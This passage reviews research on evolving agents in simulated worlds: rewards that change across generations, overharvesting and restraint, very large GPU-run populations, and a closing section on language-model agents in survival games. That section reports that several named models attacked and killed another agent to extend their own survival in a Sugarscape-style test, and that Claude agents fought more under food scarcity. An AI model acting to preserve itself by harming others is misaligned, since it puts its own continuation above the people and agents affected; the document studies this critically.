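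In a second world, each agent had 32 genes and two parents, so kinship could take any of 33 values from 0 to 1. To breed, agents had to stand next to one another, which was dangerous among strangers. The agents appeared to solve this by gathering in one part of the map when they were ready to mate.

### Rewards that change from mother to child

Abrantes and colleagues fixed their agents' reward in advance, whereas Ackley and Littman's agents had inherited the networks that produced their rewards. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) let offspring inherit reward functions with random mutations, and positive rewards for food evolved. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) based changes to the reward on the mother's experience instead of making them at random.

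Bailey's agents live for up to 200 seconds in a simulated three-dimensional world, where they eat plants, breed in pairs and can eat one another. An agent's reward at each moment is

*R* = θ(food) × food eaten + θ(young) × offspring + θ(pain) × pain + Σⱼ θⱼ × change in item *j*

Agents can give one another the four kinds of item *j*, which include coins. Each θ sets how much reward an agent gets for one kind of event. Bailey chose the starting values by hand: 0.3 for food, 1 for offspring, −1 for pain, 0.3 for coins and 0.1 for each of the other items. All the values except the one for pain can change.

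When a mother gives birth, the program compares the reward she has received from each source with the amount she inherited as expected for her age. If she has received more from coins than expected, her child inherits a slightly higher θ for coins and a higher expectation. If she has received less, the child inherits lower values for both. Agents that waste time on coins tend to have fewer children, so fewer newborns inherit the higher θ.

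All the agents share one network, which reinforcement learning keeps changing. Each agent's rewards influence only how that shared network changes, so an agent with an unusual set of rewards doesn't get a network suited to them. Bailey compares the result to a majority vote.

### Coins, vitamins and poisons

Coins were useless in this world, but the agents had learned to collect them because of the starting reward. Populations survived at a constant supply of up to 30 coins every 10 seconds, but always died out at 50 or more because collecting coins left agents too little time to eat and breed. Bailey then raised the supply gradually from 10 to well beyond 50. Every population with fixed rewards died out, even those whose networks kept learning, although learning helped them last longer.

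Most populations whose rewards could change survived. Bailey also tried coins that acted as poisons and coins that acted as vitamins, which added energy and made breeding more likely. The table leaves out runs in which the agents' bodies could evolve.

| Effect of coins | Populations that survived | Final θ for coins | Final θ for food |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, supply rising slowly | 8 of 10 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
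| None, supply rising fast | 10 of 12 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Weak vitamin, supply rising fast | 6 of 6 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Strong vitamin, supply rising fast | 6 of 6 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Weak poison, supply rising slowly | 9 of 12 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Strong poison, supply rising fast | 0 of 12 | – | – |

The reward for offspring stayed close to 1 in all the surviving groups. Agents that came to depend on vitamins lost most of their reward for ordinary food. A further test added coins, which the population had never seen. The reward for coins began near zero and stayed there when the coins were useless, but rose to its maximum of 1 when they were vitamins.

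The rule for updating rewards was the same for coins and vitamins, so the contrast between them suggests that survival and breeding guided the changes. Bailey could have tested this more directly by choosing mothers at random, as Yaeger and colleagues did with parents in their replays. If the reward for useless coins had still fallen, differences in breeding could not have been the reason.

Letting the agents' bodies evolve as well did not always help. When the coin supply rose fast, none of 12 such populations survived. Bailey suggests that harmful body mutations weakened the agents before their rewards could adapt. When the supply rose slowly, 9 of 12 survived. In the run Bailey illustrates, the agents became smaller and shorter-lived, and their population grew so large that it could collect almost all the coins without dying out.

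Because training pushes agents toward more reward, they might in principle have behaved in ways that raised their descendants' θ values without helping them survive. Bailey found no general rise in θ under constant conditions. Agents also gave one another items and sent signals, but neither showed a consistent trend, and none of Bailey's tests required agents to help one another.

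## Overexploitation and restraint in worlds that never reset, 2015–2026

An agent can harm others by eating food before it has had time to regrow. If enough agents do this, they destroy the food supply they all need. This is the tragedy of the commons, which Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Turner argued in 1993 that artificial agents sharing a limited resource could run into the same problem. Agents avoid it through restraint, leaving food uneaten so that it can regrow.

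### A patch shared by ten agents

Suppose a patch can hold 100 units of food. When it holds *P* units, it regrows at each step by

0.1*P*(1 − *P*/100)

Regrowth is slow when the patch is nearly empty, because little food is left to spread, and when it is nearly full, because there is little room. It is fastest at 50 units, where the patch regrows by 2.5 units per step, so no group of agents can take more than 2.5 units per step for long.

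If ten agents take 0.2 units each, the patch settles near 72 units, where it regrows by the 2 units they take. If one agent starts taking 0.4, it doubles its gain and the patch survives. The patch also survives if a second agent does the same, but not if a third does.

| Agents taking 0.4 | Total harvest per step | Where the patch settles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 72 units |
| One | 2.2 | 67 units |
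| Two | 2.4 | 60 units |
| Three | 2.6 | empty |

More agents have the same effect as greedier ones, since thirteen agents taking 0.2 each would also harvest 2.6. Late restraint may not help, because once the patch has fallen below about 28 units, it regrows less than even the original harvest of 2.

The third greedy agent may still gain by switching. The patch takes a little over 200 steps to run out, and in that time the agent collects about 86 units, which would take about 430 steps at its old rate. If agents live for only 300 steps, selection favours the switch, and their descendants inherit an empty patch. Non-episodic worlds are useful for studying restraint because they allow this depletion to happen. If an experimenter refilled the patch every 100 steps, it would never run out and greed would have no drawback.

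Restraint can spread more easily if overexploitation harms only the agents nearby. In a world with many separate patches, greedy agents use up the food in their own patch and starve, while restrained agents elsewhere survive and can later move into the emptied patches. But a greedy agent that enters a restrained patch still outbreeds its neighbours, so whether restraint spreads depends on how often greedy agents enter these patches and how quickly greedy groups die out.

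*Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) compared local and shared resources in a model of harvesters whose strategies change by cultural selection. When the resource was local, 98% of the populations lasted 1,000 steps. They overharvested at first, and by step 100 they had fallen to about 40% of their peak mass. When all the harvesters drew on one global resource, every population died out, on average at step 123. The survivors in the local version also defended their territory, so restraint alone may not explain their survival.

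### Foragers that leave in time

Aubert-Kato, Witkowski and Ikegami (2015), in *The Hunger Games*, evolved agents that searched a flat map for patches of food. The agents' strategies ranged from frugal to greedy. The researchers compared these strategies to the game of chicken, in which a player does best by being aggressive if the other gives way, but both do badly if neither gives way. An agent gave way by moving to another patch, which also gave the food it left behind a chance to recover.

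Each strategy was stable as long as only one population lived in the world. When the researchers put separately evolved groups into the same world, the same group always came to dominate. Its agents timed their departures well and used patches without emptying them. The food and the population then rose and fell in cycles, as prey and predator populations do.

These agents were restrained in effect, but they may simply have left each patch when they could eat faster elsewhere. As a patch thins out, an agent takes longer to find each item, so it eventually benefits from moving, and the regrowth is a by-product. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could prevent food from regrowing in abandoned patches and see whether agents still evolved to leave at the same time.

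### A grid that ran for a million steps

In 2023, Hamon and colleagues built a world on a grid of 200 by 400 squares and ran it for a million steps without a reset. A run starts with 330 agents and 16,000 items of food, and the population cannot exceed 1,000. Each agent sees the 15-by-15 block of squares around it and can move in four directions or stay still.

Food grows mainly next to other food. At each step, the chance that an item appears on an empty square is

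*p* = *p*ᵢ*c*(*x*) + 0.00005

where *p*ᵢ is 0.002 if there is food on a neighbouring square and 0 if there isn't. The factor *c*(*x*) stands for climate and rises from about 0.01 at one end of the grid to 1 at the other. At the rich end, a square beside food therefore fills about 41 times as fast as a square on bare ground. An agent that eats the last item in a rich area loses nearly all the growth it could have had there.

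The small constant keeps food from disappearing permanently. If agents stripped the whole grid, about four items would still appear per step. An agent uses 0.025 units of energy per step and gains 1 unit from an item, so it needs one item every 40 steps. Four items per step could feed at most about 160 agents, and only if they found every item as soon as it appeared.

An agent is born with 3 units of energy, the most it can store. It produces a child whenever it has kept its energy above a threshold for 140 steps. It dies at the age of 650 steps, or earlier if its energy stays too low for 200 steps. An agent can therefore have at most four offspring, however much it eats. A well-fed agent loses nothing by leaving food alone, unlike in the patch example, where a greedy agent doubled its gain. Overexploitation can still happen because well-fed agents multiply, and 1,000 of them need 25 items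 per step.

### Boom, near-collapse and two ways of living

In the run that Hamon and colleagues analysed in detail, food was plentiful at first and the population grew quickly. Agents that kept moving did well because they found food wherever they went. But the agents ate food faster than it regrew, until most of the map was bare and only a few patches survived, mainly in the corners. The decline then stopped, though food and population continued to rise and fall together over shorter periods.

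From about step 200,000, two kinds of agent coexisted. Travellers moved in nearly straight lines and ate whatever they saw, including isolated items that appeared on bare ground. Stayers remained beside a patch, ate occasionally and waited for the food to spread. Hamon and colleagues contrast this with the 2015 study, in which one strategy took over. They note that the earlier agents had simpler networks and bred according to a fitness function. Either difference, or some other difference between the two worlds, could explain the contrast.

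To test for restraint, they took 50 agents from the end of the run and put each one alone in a small world. The agent could not breed and the food did not regrow. They divided the test into windows of 20 steps and calculated the agent's greediness as

*G* = *C*ᵣ/*T*ᵣ

where *T*ᵣ is the number of windows in which the agent had food in view and *C*ᵣ is the number of those in which it ate. An agent that saw food in 40 windows and ate in 30 of them has a greediness of 0.75.

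Nine of the 50 agents were significantly less greedy where food was plentiful than where it was scarce, and the other 41 showed no significant difference. Chance alone would produce only two or three significant differences among 50 agents, so the result is probably real.

The nine may have eaten only what they needed. Suppose an agent eats one item every 40 steps if it can. When surrounded by food, it sees some in every window and eats in half of them, so its greediness is 0.5. When food is so scarce that it sees some in only five widely separated windows, it eats in all five, so its greediness is 1. The agent leaves food to regrow, which may benefit its descendants, but it gives up nothing by doing so.

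### More agents, more eating

Hamon and colleagues also tested whether agents eat more when other agents are around. They used the same kind of small world but let the agents breed after 20 steps, so newcomers soon appeared. The average amount eaten per agent rose significantly at every food density they tried. After this rise, the agents slowed down again, spread out and stayed near food without eating it.

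The researchers interpret the rise as restrained agents responding to competition. This would make sense, because food left for later is worth less to an agent if a neighbour is likely to take it first. However, the average included the newcomers, which carried mutations and may have eaten more than their parents. Comparing what the original agent alone ate before and after it had neighbours would distinguish between these explanations.

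### One restrained population in five runs

Hamon and colleagues conclude that agents under survival-based selection learn to forage sustainably. Their evidence shows that this can happen but not that it usually does, because three of the five populations collapsed even after the researchers had adjusted the settings to find a stable world.

The fifth population survived without much restraint. Its agents stripped the map of patches and lived on the items that appeared on bare ground. Nearly all were travellers, and stayers appeared only for short periods, perhaps when a few patches had gone uneaten long enough to grow. Lasting restraint evolved in one of the five runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Populations might also do better in a larger world, where more agents elsewhere would survive a local collapse.

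Hamon and colleagues also did not run the same grid with a different method of selection, such as a fitness function for food eaten or parents chosen at random, which would have let them check whether the breeding rule was responsible. The layout of the food may have mattered more, since only the population with stayers had large patches in the corners.

Kinship could be another cause. A child appears on its parent's square, so a stayer that leaves food uneaten leaves it largely to its own offspring. Hamon and colleagues suggested this but left it for later work. Hamon's doctoral thesis, *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reports the same five runs and mentions the study of parental feeding by Taylor-Davies and colleagues as a follow-up. That study cannot test whether kinship causes restraint, because its plants sprout at random and eating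 one doesn't slow the growth of others. Its method of starting newborns at random places would work, though. If stayers then disappeared, kinship would be a likely reason for their restraint.

### Counting the food left behind

Montanier and Bredeche used a better measure of restraint and far more runs in their 2011 study of agents that left food for others. They took the amount an agent could have eaten, given the room in its battery, and subtracted the amount it ate. If an item holds 50 units and an agent has room for only 20 and eats 15, it shows 5 units of restraint, not 35. A full agent that ignores food scores zero, whereas Hamon and colleagues' measure would record it as less greedy.

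Each world had 100 agents and 800 food items. After an agent ate from an item, the item disappeared for a time proportional to the amount eaten. The researchers tested 16 maximum delays, from 25 to 400 steps, with 600 runs of each. When the maximum was under 100 steps, agents typically ate nearly all they could. At 100 steps or more, they evolved to leave some food. Fewer agents remained active as the delays grew longer, so restraint reduced the effects of scarcity but did not remove them.

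Food in this world always grows back, so agents can starve but can't permanently destroy their supply. Eating less doesn't speed up regrowth, which takes eight steps per unit when the longest delay is 400 steps. An item returns 400 steps after an agent takes all 50 units, or 80 steps after it takes 10. Restraint helps by keeping more items available for whichever agent needs one next, and is fairly safe for an agent with a full battery, which holds enough energy for 800 steps, twice the length of a generation.

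### Learning to be greedy

Agents that learn during their lives often destroy their food supply. In *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem* (Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis, 2024), agents repeatedly choose between two ways of gathering. A moderate agent gathers only when its energy is below a set level, such as 50 units, while a greedy agent gathers all the time.

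The supply starts at 500 units per agent and grows by 0.5% per step. An agent uses 2 units of energy per step and can gather up to 5. A lone moderate agent can live indefinitely, because 500 units produce 2.5 new ones per step. A lone greedy agent empties the supply in about 140 steps. By then it has stored about 500 units of energy, which keep it alive for another 260 steps or so.

Each agent had 30 networks of its own, and after every step the program replaced the lowest-scoring one with a mutated mixture of two better ones. This is neuroevolution within one agent's lifetime, since the agents did not breed or inherit anything from each other. For comparison, Payne and colleagues also trained agents by reinforcement learning. They ran each version 30 times.

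Most lone agents of both kinds learned to be greedy and starved. Of those that used reinforcement learning and had two choices, 16% survived for 1,000 steps, because they had not learned to be greedy in time. Lone agents with a memory of the last 25 steps often noticed that the food supply was falling and gathered less. Memory helped groups of ten much less. Groups with evolving networks cut back as the food ran down, but too late, and agents survived all 3,000 steps in only 14% of runs.

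Restraint is harder in a group because one agent's choice makes little difference to the supply. If nine of ten agents are moderate, they use 18 units per step on average and the greedy one takes 5. The total of 23 is below the 25 units that the supply produces at the start, so the greedy agent gets more at no immediate risk. If five are greedy, the total is 35 and the supply runs down. An agent that then cuts back saves at most 3 units per step, and the others can take them.

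The reward also encouraged greed. It was the logarithm of the agent's stored energy, so it kept rising as the agent stored more, even if the agent already had enough to last hundreds of steps. Because the agents learned from a reward for accumulation, these results do not show what would evolve if agents only had to survive and breed.

Resets do not always favour greed. Payne and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of this experiment, a lone agent that could start again after starving became moderate after a few deaths and stayed that way, but groups still failed. An agent can learn from repeated attempts that its supply is limited, but in a group it still gains an advantage by taking more than the others.

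Reward-trained agents had similar trouble in Commons Harvest, one of the test worlds in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022). Apples stop regrowing once agents have eaten a whole patch, and self-interested agents did not learn to harvest sustainably. Agents can also "zap" one another. In one test, a group shares the apples with two greedy outsiders, so to succeed it must limit its own harvest and drive the outsiders away from its patches. Hamon and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, similarly concluded that groups of self-interested learners avoid the tragedy of the commons only with some further mechanism, such as punishment or reputation.

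Agents can also learn to look after a resource if they have the right tools. Hamon's thesis describes preliminary experiments in which four agents learned to farm through reward. They removed useless plants that were crowding out a useful one and carried water to the crop. An agent could also briefly stop others from harvesting the plants around it. Farming was more likely when the agents explored more and gave more weight to later rewards, and when wild food was scarce.

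### A second source of energy

Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026), in *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, point out that the agents in the 2015 and 2023 studies all shared a single way of getting food, which left them vulnerable to the tragedy of the commons. In their own study, an agent can either graze by moving more slowly than average or get energy by touching an agent that has more.

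Agents breed and die according to their energy, but the program also selects between groups. In each of 2,000 generations, it scores 50 groups on the energy they gain by grazing minus the energy they use, and on how long their members live. It then adjusts the parts of the network that all members of a group share. In the evolved groups, some agents lived mainly by grazing and others mainly by exchange, and individuals switched between the two during their lives.

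This is weak evidence that groups can avoid overexploitation, because grazing in this world doesn't use up any food. An agent's gain depends only on how much slower it moves than the average. An agent that moves 3 when the average is 5 gains 0.2 per step, but if every agent slows to 3, none gains anything. Each group also includes five agents that cannot die, so it can't go extinct. The training results come from only three seeds.

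### Little evidence on hoarding

Researchers have rarely measured hoarding in worlds like these. An agent hoards when it gathers or holds more than it uses and so denies others the surplus, and the rules often make this difficult or impossible. Hamon and colleagues' grid agents cannot carry food, and a full store of energy lasts them only 120 steps. Montanier and Bredeche's agents lose whatever they gather beyond their battery capacity. In Chaturvedi and colleagues' world, energy flows automatically from richer agents to poorer ones on contact, so an agent can keep a surplus only by staying away from others.

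Payne and colleagues' greedy agents come closest. They stored far more than they immediately needed, and the supply failed as a result. But the researchers had given them greed as an option and rewarded them for their stores. Bailey's agents similarly collected useless coins because they began with a reward for collecting them.

In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), some selfish language-model agents hoard resources instead of giving them to their children. The researchers assigned these agents a selfish type, so the hoarding did not evolve. Selfish agents did badly in every version of that world.

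An experiment on the evolution of hoarding would need agents that can choose whether to store food. The experimenter would have to record how much each agent stores, how much of it the agent later uses, and whether its neighbours go hungry. Without a record of later use, saving for a lean period would look the same as hoarding.

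## Worlds with tens of thousands of agents, 2024–2026

Polyworld took about 13 seconds to compute one time step for some 300 agents. In October 2025, Bejjani and colleagues described worlds with over 60,000 agents that ran at about 40 steps per second on one graphics processor. These worlds computed roughly 100,000 times as many agent decisions per second as Polyworld.

A graphics processor does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, which suits a population whose networks have the same shape but different weights. The world has to run there too, or the computer loses time moving data between processors. The simulator used for the 60,000-agent runs, which Wang, Van Amburg and colleagues describe in *DIRT*, therefore computes the terrain, water, food and agents on the graphics processor. Wang and colleagues list an earlier simulator, MAgent, that is advertised as supporting over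 a million agents, but it has deaths and no births, and its agents learn from a reward.

Memory is the next limit. A world with room for 131,072 agents, each with 22,465 weights, must store about three billion weights, which take up 6 gigabytes at two bytes each. At this precision, a weight just above 1 can change only in steps of about 0.008, so rounding would usually erase a mutation of 0.003, and Bejjani and colleagues found that they needed larger mutations. Restarting a run from the same seed also no longer repeats it exactly, because the processor may add numbers in a different order each time and the small rounding differences grow.

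Kanagawa and Doya used the speed for a longer run instead. They simulated predators and prey for 10.24 million steps in about 40 hours, long enough to see the two populations rise and fall in cycles of about a million steps.

### JaxLife's agents and robots

In *JaxLife*, Chris Lu, Michael Beukman and colleagues made the world more complicated rather than larger. Their standard run had 128 agents and 32 robots and lasted 65,536 steps. Agents evolve by survival-based selection, eat energy from the ground and can make the land more fertile. The robots don't breed, evolve or use energy. Each follows a short program, which an agent can replace by sending the robot a message.

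The researchers proved that enough robots could carry out any computation, and programmed some by hand to patrol, fertilise land or push agents along. The behaviour that evolved was simpler. In the run they illustrate, agents created diagonal stripes of fertile land and travelled along them, and the robots followed the same stripes and made them more fertile. The stripes later collapsed.

Lu and colleagues also measured how much a small change in an incoming message would alter an agent's actions. This sensitivity rose gradually in smaller populations but stayed near zero with 256 agents, perhaps because messages from so many neighbours were too unpredictable to be useful. The researchers did not test whether agents fed or bred less without messages, so the messages may not have helped even in the smaller populations. The 256-agent population also had sharp declines when its main food source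 ran out.

### Water, energy and biomass

Bejjani and colleagues kept their agents' choices simple and enlarged the world. Their largest grid has over a million squares (1,024 by 1,024). Agents have to gather water, energy and biomass, the material their bodies are made of. Every action uses some water and energy. The water runs back downhill, while the energy disappears, and new energy grows slowly on uneaten biomass.

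The total amount of biomass never changes. A parent gives a fixed amount to each child, and a dead agent's biomass stays where it died. If a world holds 10,000 units and each agent needs 10, it can support at most 1,000 agents. If 200 of them die where no living agent can reach, the limit falls to 800.

Every agent senses its age, health and stores, and the resources on its square. The experimenters can add a compass, which tells the agent which way it is facing, and sight of the 7-by-7 block of squares around it. The networks have no memory, so an agent can't recall where it last drank. Children inherit their parent's weights with mutations that have a standard deviation of 0.03. Runs last two million steps unless the population dies out.

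### Deaths on the beach

In the Beach experiment, the map was part water and part dry land, and agents could neither see nor attack. Bejjani and colleagues describe a typical run on a 256-by-256 grid in which agents had no compass. By step 5,000, the agents that started on land had died from lack of water, and those in the water had multiplied. Some of these then strayed onto land, failed to find their way back and died. By step 50,000, their bodies had nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land. The population shrank because too little biomass was left in the water. By step 125,000, almost all the biomass was on land, and the last agent died around step 185,000.

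A population with a compass started the same way, but around step 150,000 some agents began to walk inland, eat the biomass and return to the water. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end. They may have followed a simple rule, such as walking inland when full of water and seaward when running low. An agent without a compass can sense that it is short of water but not which way to go.

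Unlike the collapses from overgrazing, this one happened because the agents' food supply moved out of reach. Every death inland increased the reward for any agent able to fetch the food.

Bejjani and colleagues called the fetching "mining" and counted it whenever biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak. They ran each setting four times.

| Squares per side | Agents at the start | Mined, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mined, no compass | Died out, no compass |
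|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The compass helped most where a simple route led to water. On an island or an isthmus, walking straight east or west always reaches water, and no population with a compass died out there. With a compass, two of four populations died out around a lake and one of four beside a channel. Without a compass, one of four died out on the island, three on the isthmus, and all four in both the lake and channel landscapes.

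Agents without a compass may have survived on the largest beach, 1,024 squares a side, only because the experiment ended before they died out. Their populations lasted about 66,000 steps on average at 128 squares a side, 146,000 at 256 and 845,000 at 512. Larger worlds may delay extinction partly because doubling a world's width doubles the length of its shore but quadruples its area, so the water holds more biomass for each stretch of shore where agents can stray.

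Bejjani and colleagues also describe mining as more effective in larger worlds, but in their figures for agents with a compass, it was less effective there. The first episode of mining removed 14% of the biomass on land on the largest grid, 44% at 256 squares a side and 82% at 64. Much of a large beach is far from water, and one group of miners can clear only the part near the water.

### How soon mining began

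Bejjani and colleagues contradict themselves on timing, writing that mining happens sooner on smaller grids and then that populations discover it much more rapidly in larger worlds. Their appendix supports the second claim. There, they ran 64 populations with a compass and 64 without in worlds 128 squares on a side, and 32 of each in worlds 512 squares on a side. They then compared how often mining and extinction occurred per step among populations where the event had not yet happened. Mining began at about six times the rate in the larger worlds, and extinction occurred at about one twenty-fifth of the rate. A compass multiplied the rate at which mining began by about 35.

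The mistaken sentence may describe only the populations that succeeded. In the original sets of four runs with a compass, mining began on average around step 56,000 on the largest grid and step 40,000 on the smallest. Small populations usually die out unless they start mining early, so the small worlds with miners are the ones where mining began early.

Extinction may also inflate the sixfold difference. An extinct population cannot discover anything, and Bejjani and colleagues do not say whether they counted the time after it died out.

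### Foraging and killing by sight

In another world, Ocean, all agents had a compass and could attack, and agents in some populations could also see. On the largest grid, sighted populations averaged about 63,000 agents and blind ones about 23,000. Sighted agents spent 50% of their steps eating and 29% moving, while blind agents spent 39% eating and 43% moving.

Even a small field of view increased the population. In a world 512 squares on a side, Bejjani and colleagues found that the population averaged about 7,200 when agents were blind, 10,300 when they saw the 3-by-3 block around them, and 13,900 when that block was moved one square forward. A 7-by-7 view raised the average to 16,700, and a 9-by-9 view added almost nothing more.

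An attack strikes every agent in the 3-by-3 block in front of the attacker. According to the appendix on attack strength, an attack does 10 points of damage and no agent can have more than 10 points of health, so an attack kills every agent it strikes. The main text is therefore correct both when it describes attacks as reducing health and when it describes them as killing outright.

| Squares per side | Steps spent attacking, sighted | Kills per attack, sighted | Steps spent attacking, blind | Kills per attack, blind |
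|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.5% | 0.73 | 6.5% | 0.24 |
| 512 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| 256 | 1.4% | 0.76 | 2.1% | 0.69 |
| 128 | 1.1% | 0.78 | 1.1% | 0.86 |

The last row leaves out one blind population that attacked in 56% of its steps on average, because its attack rate rose sharply as it died out. Bejjani and colleagues describe the sighted agents' results as a kill rate of about 75%, but one attack can kill several agents, so fewer than 75% of attacks may have killed anyone. Blind agents' results varied widely, from 0.38 to 1.07 kills per attack in the four runs at 256 squares a side. Sighted agents almost never crowded into corners, but blind agents often did, and an attack there is likely to hit something whatever its direction.

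Differences in population density also complicate the comparison. On the largest grid, sighted agents filled about 6% of the squares. If they were scattered at random, an unaimed attack on nine squares would kill 0.54 of them on average, and their attacks actually killed 0.73. Blind agents filled about 2.2% of the squares, so an unaimed attack would kill 0.20, and theirs killed 0.24. Most of the gap between sighted and blind agents could therefore come from sighted agents having more neighbours to hit. Sighted agents may still have aimed, particularly if they kept apart, because an unaimed attack would then hit fewer neighbours than this estimate assumes. Comparing how often they attacked with and without another agent in view would show more clearly whether they aimed.

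Even infrequent attacks can kill many agents. On the largest grid, a sighted agent that attacks in 1.5% of its steps and averages 0.73 kills per attack kills about 1.1 agents per 100 steps. At that rate, the average agent in a steady population has about a two in three chance of being killed within 100 steps. Blind agents killed more overall, about 1.6 per 100 steps.

The appendix on attack strength provides better evidence that selection shaped aggression. When Bejjani and colleagues halved the damage from each attack, sighted agents attacked less often and killed fewer agents per attack, and their populations grew. Fewer kills per attack would follow from the rules alone, because a healthy adult now survives the first blow. But the agents could have kept attacking as often as before, and they evolved to attack less. Halving the damage again made little further difference. In Polyworld,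 by contrast, the amount of fighting had changed while the rules stayed the same.

Bejjani and colleagues counted kills but not what the killers then ate, so it is less clear whether attackers gained food or only had fewer rivals. Agents inherit a colour that others can see, but the researchers do not report whether any agents used it to avoid attacking relatives. Newborns have some protection because they appear behind their parents and attacks go forward.

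### Steadier runs or new behaviour

Bejjani and colleagues' counts support the claim that some behaviours are much more likely in larger worlds, but not their stronger conclusion that these behaviours appear only in sufficiently large worlds. Agents with a compass learned to mine in two of four runs on the smallest grid. Mining without a compass appeared once on a grid 256 squares a side, in a run that began with 8,192 agents. Sighted agents foraged about as well in populations of 1,100 as in populations of 63,000.

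The starting number of agents hardly mattered. On a 256 × 256 grid, populations with a compass mined as often starting with 128 agents as with 8,192, because all of them reached a similar size within 50,000 steps. The food supply mattered more. Increasing the initial biomass on the same map raised the average peak population from about 1,600 to 5,400, and made mining more reliable and extinction rarer. More agents produce more births, and so more mutations that might lead to mining. Larger worlds also made up for less suitable networks. Agents with single-layer networks died out in every run on the 256 × 256 grid but mined consistently at 512 × 512.

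Bejjani and colleagues tested whether large worlds are steadier simply because they average out the luck of many small areas. They divided the same total area and number of agents into four worlds of 512 squares a side, sixteen of 256 or sixty-four of 128. If size only averaged out luck, they reasoned, mining would be equally common in all three sets. Among agents with a compass, mining appeared in all four of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 middle ones, but unreliably in the smallest, where many populations died out.

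This rules out simple averaging but leaves another explanation based on luck. Suppose a small world has a 50% chance of discovering mining. A large world made of sixteen such areas would then have a 99.998% chance of at least one discovery, and the first miners' descendants could spread to the other fifteen areas, which they couldn't do if the areas were separate worlds. An experimenter could test this by walling a large world into sixteen parts, counting the discoveries, and then repeating the experiment with gaps in the walls.

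The best candidate for something new at this scale is a pattern across the whole map, because a small world has little room for groups with very different histories. In one of the largest Beach worlds, agents cleared the land, biomass built up again at the two ends of the beach, and separate groups there resumed mining.

Other studies from 2026 did not test these effects of size. Ge and Cheng's world can hold 10,000 agents, but the energy each one needs to stay alive rises steeply above 800 agents and is 86 times the normal amount at 2,000. In November, *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) described foragers, each with 300 weights, that evolved without a fitness function in a world where births stopped at 61 agents. *Microcosmos* (Tensen, Regan and colleagues, 2026) presented a simulator for flexible, thread-like creatures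 that swim in a thick fluid. Its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of particles, which should make large populations practical, but evolving the creatures on a large scale is still a long-term goal.

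## Language-model agents in survival worlds, 2023–2026

Most neural-network agents in earlier worlds began with random weights and had to evolve or learn nearly everything they did. A large language model, by contrast, has learned from a huge amount of human writing before the simulation begins. The simulation program sends the model a text prompt describing the agent's surroundings, energy and possible actions, and the model returns an action and sometimes a message to other agents. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with such agents, which made plans, remembered events and talked to one another. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that these agents did not have to compete for scarce resources. Worlds built after Park's added hunger, death and sometimes birth.

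The model's weights stay the same throughout these simulations, so a child can differ from its parent only through text, such as a changed prompt or notes that an earlier agent left behind. In some worlds, the child receives no such text.

It is hard to tell which behaviours evolved when the agents are language models. People have written a great deal about fighting over food, sharing it and raising children, so a model can produce these behaviours at the first time step, before any agent has died or bred. Selection inside the simulation explains a trait only if agents inherit differences in that trait, and it spreads because those differences affect how many offspring they leave.

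### Attacks and sharing without inheritance

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, based their world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents with simple rules compete for resources. Each agent lives on a 30-by-30 grid, where it uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gains 50 from each food source. It can also give energy to other agents, kill them to take their energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The prompt sets no goal but states that agents without energy die and that killing others is a way to get more.

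In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and no food. Each could last about 20 steps by standing still, or about 40 if it immediately killed the other. The table shows the fraction of trials in which agents attacked or shared, with the standard prompt and with an added sentence telling them they were players in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" | Shared, "game" |
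|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but their averages and standard deviations are consistent with six per condition. If so, GPT-4o would have attacked in five of six trials with the standard prompt and one of six with the extra sentence. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the extra sentence had no effect. The results also don't support their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

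No agent reproduced in these trials, so selection cannot have produced the attacks. Masumori and Ikegami attribute them to the survival-oriented reasoning found throughout human writing. They also ran a world with plentiful food and no attacks, using GPT-4o-mini. Agents there reproduced without instructions to do so, and the population grew exponentially. But every child ran on the same model with the same rules, and the researchers describe no behavioural trait passing from parent to child, so the growth need not have involved evolution.

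### What scarcity changed

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied how much food agents needed to survive. In each game, 16 agents run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered, traded and fought on a 9-by-9 grid for up to 60 turns. When agents needed 2 units of food per turn, they made 76 attacks in one run and 85 in another. At 7 units per turn, they made 19. Completed trades peaked at 29 when the requirement was 5 units, compared with 11 or 12 at the lowest level and 8 at the highest.

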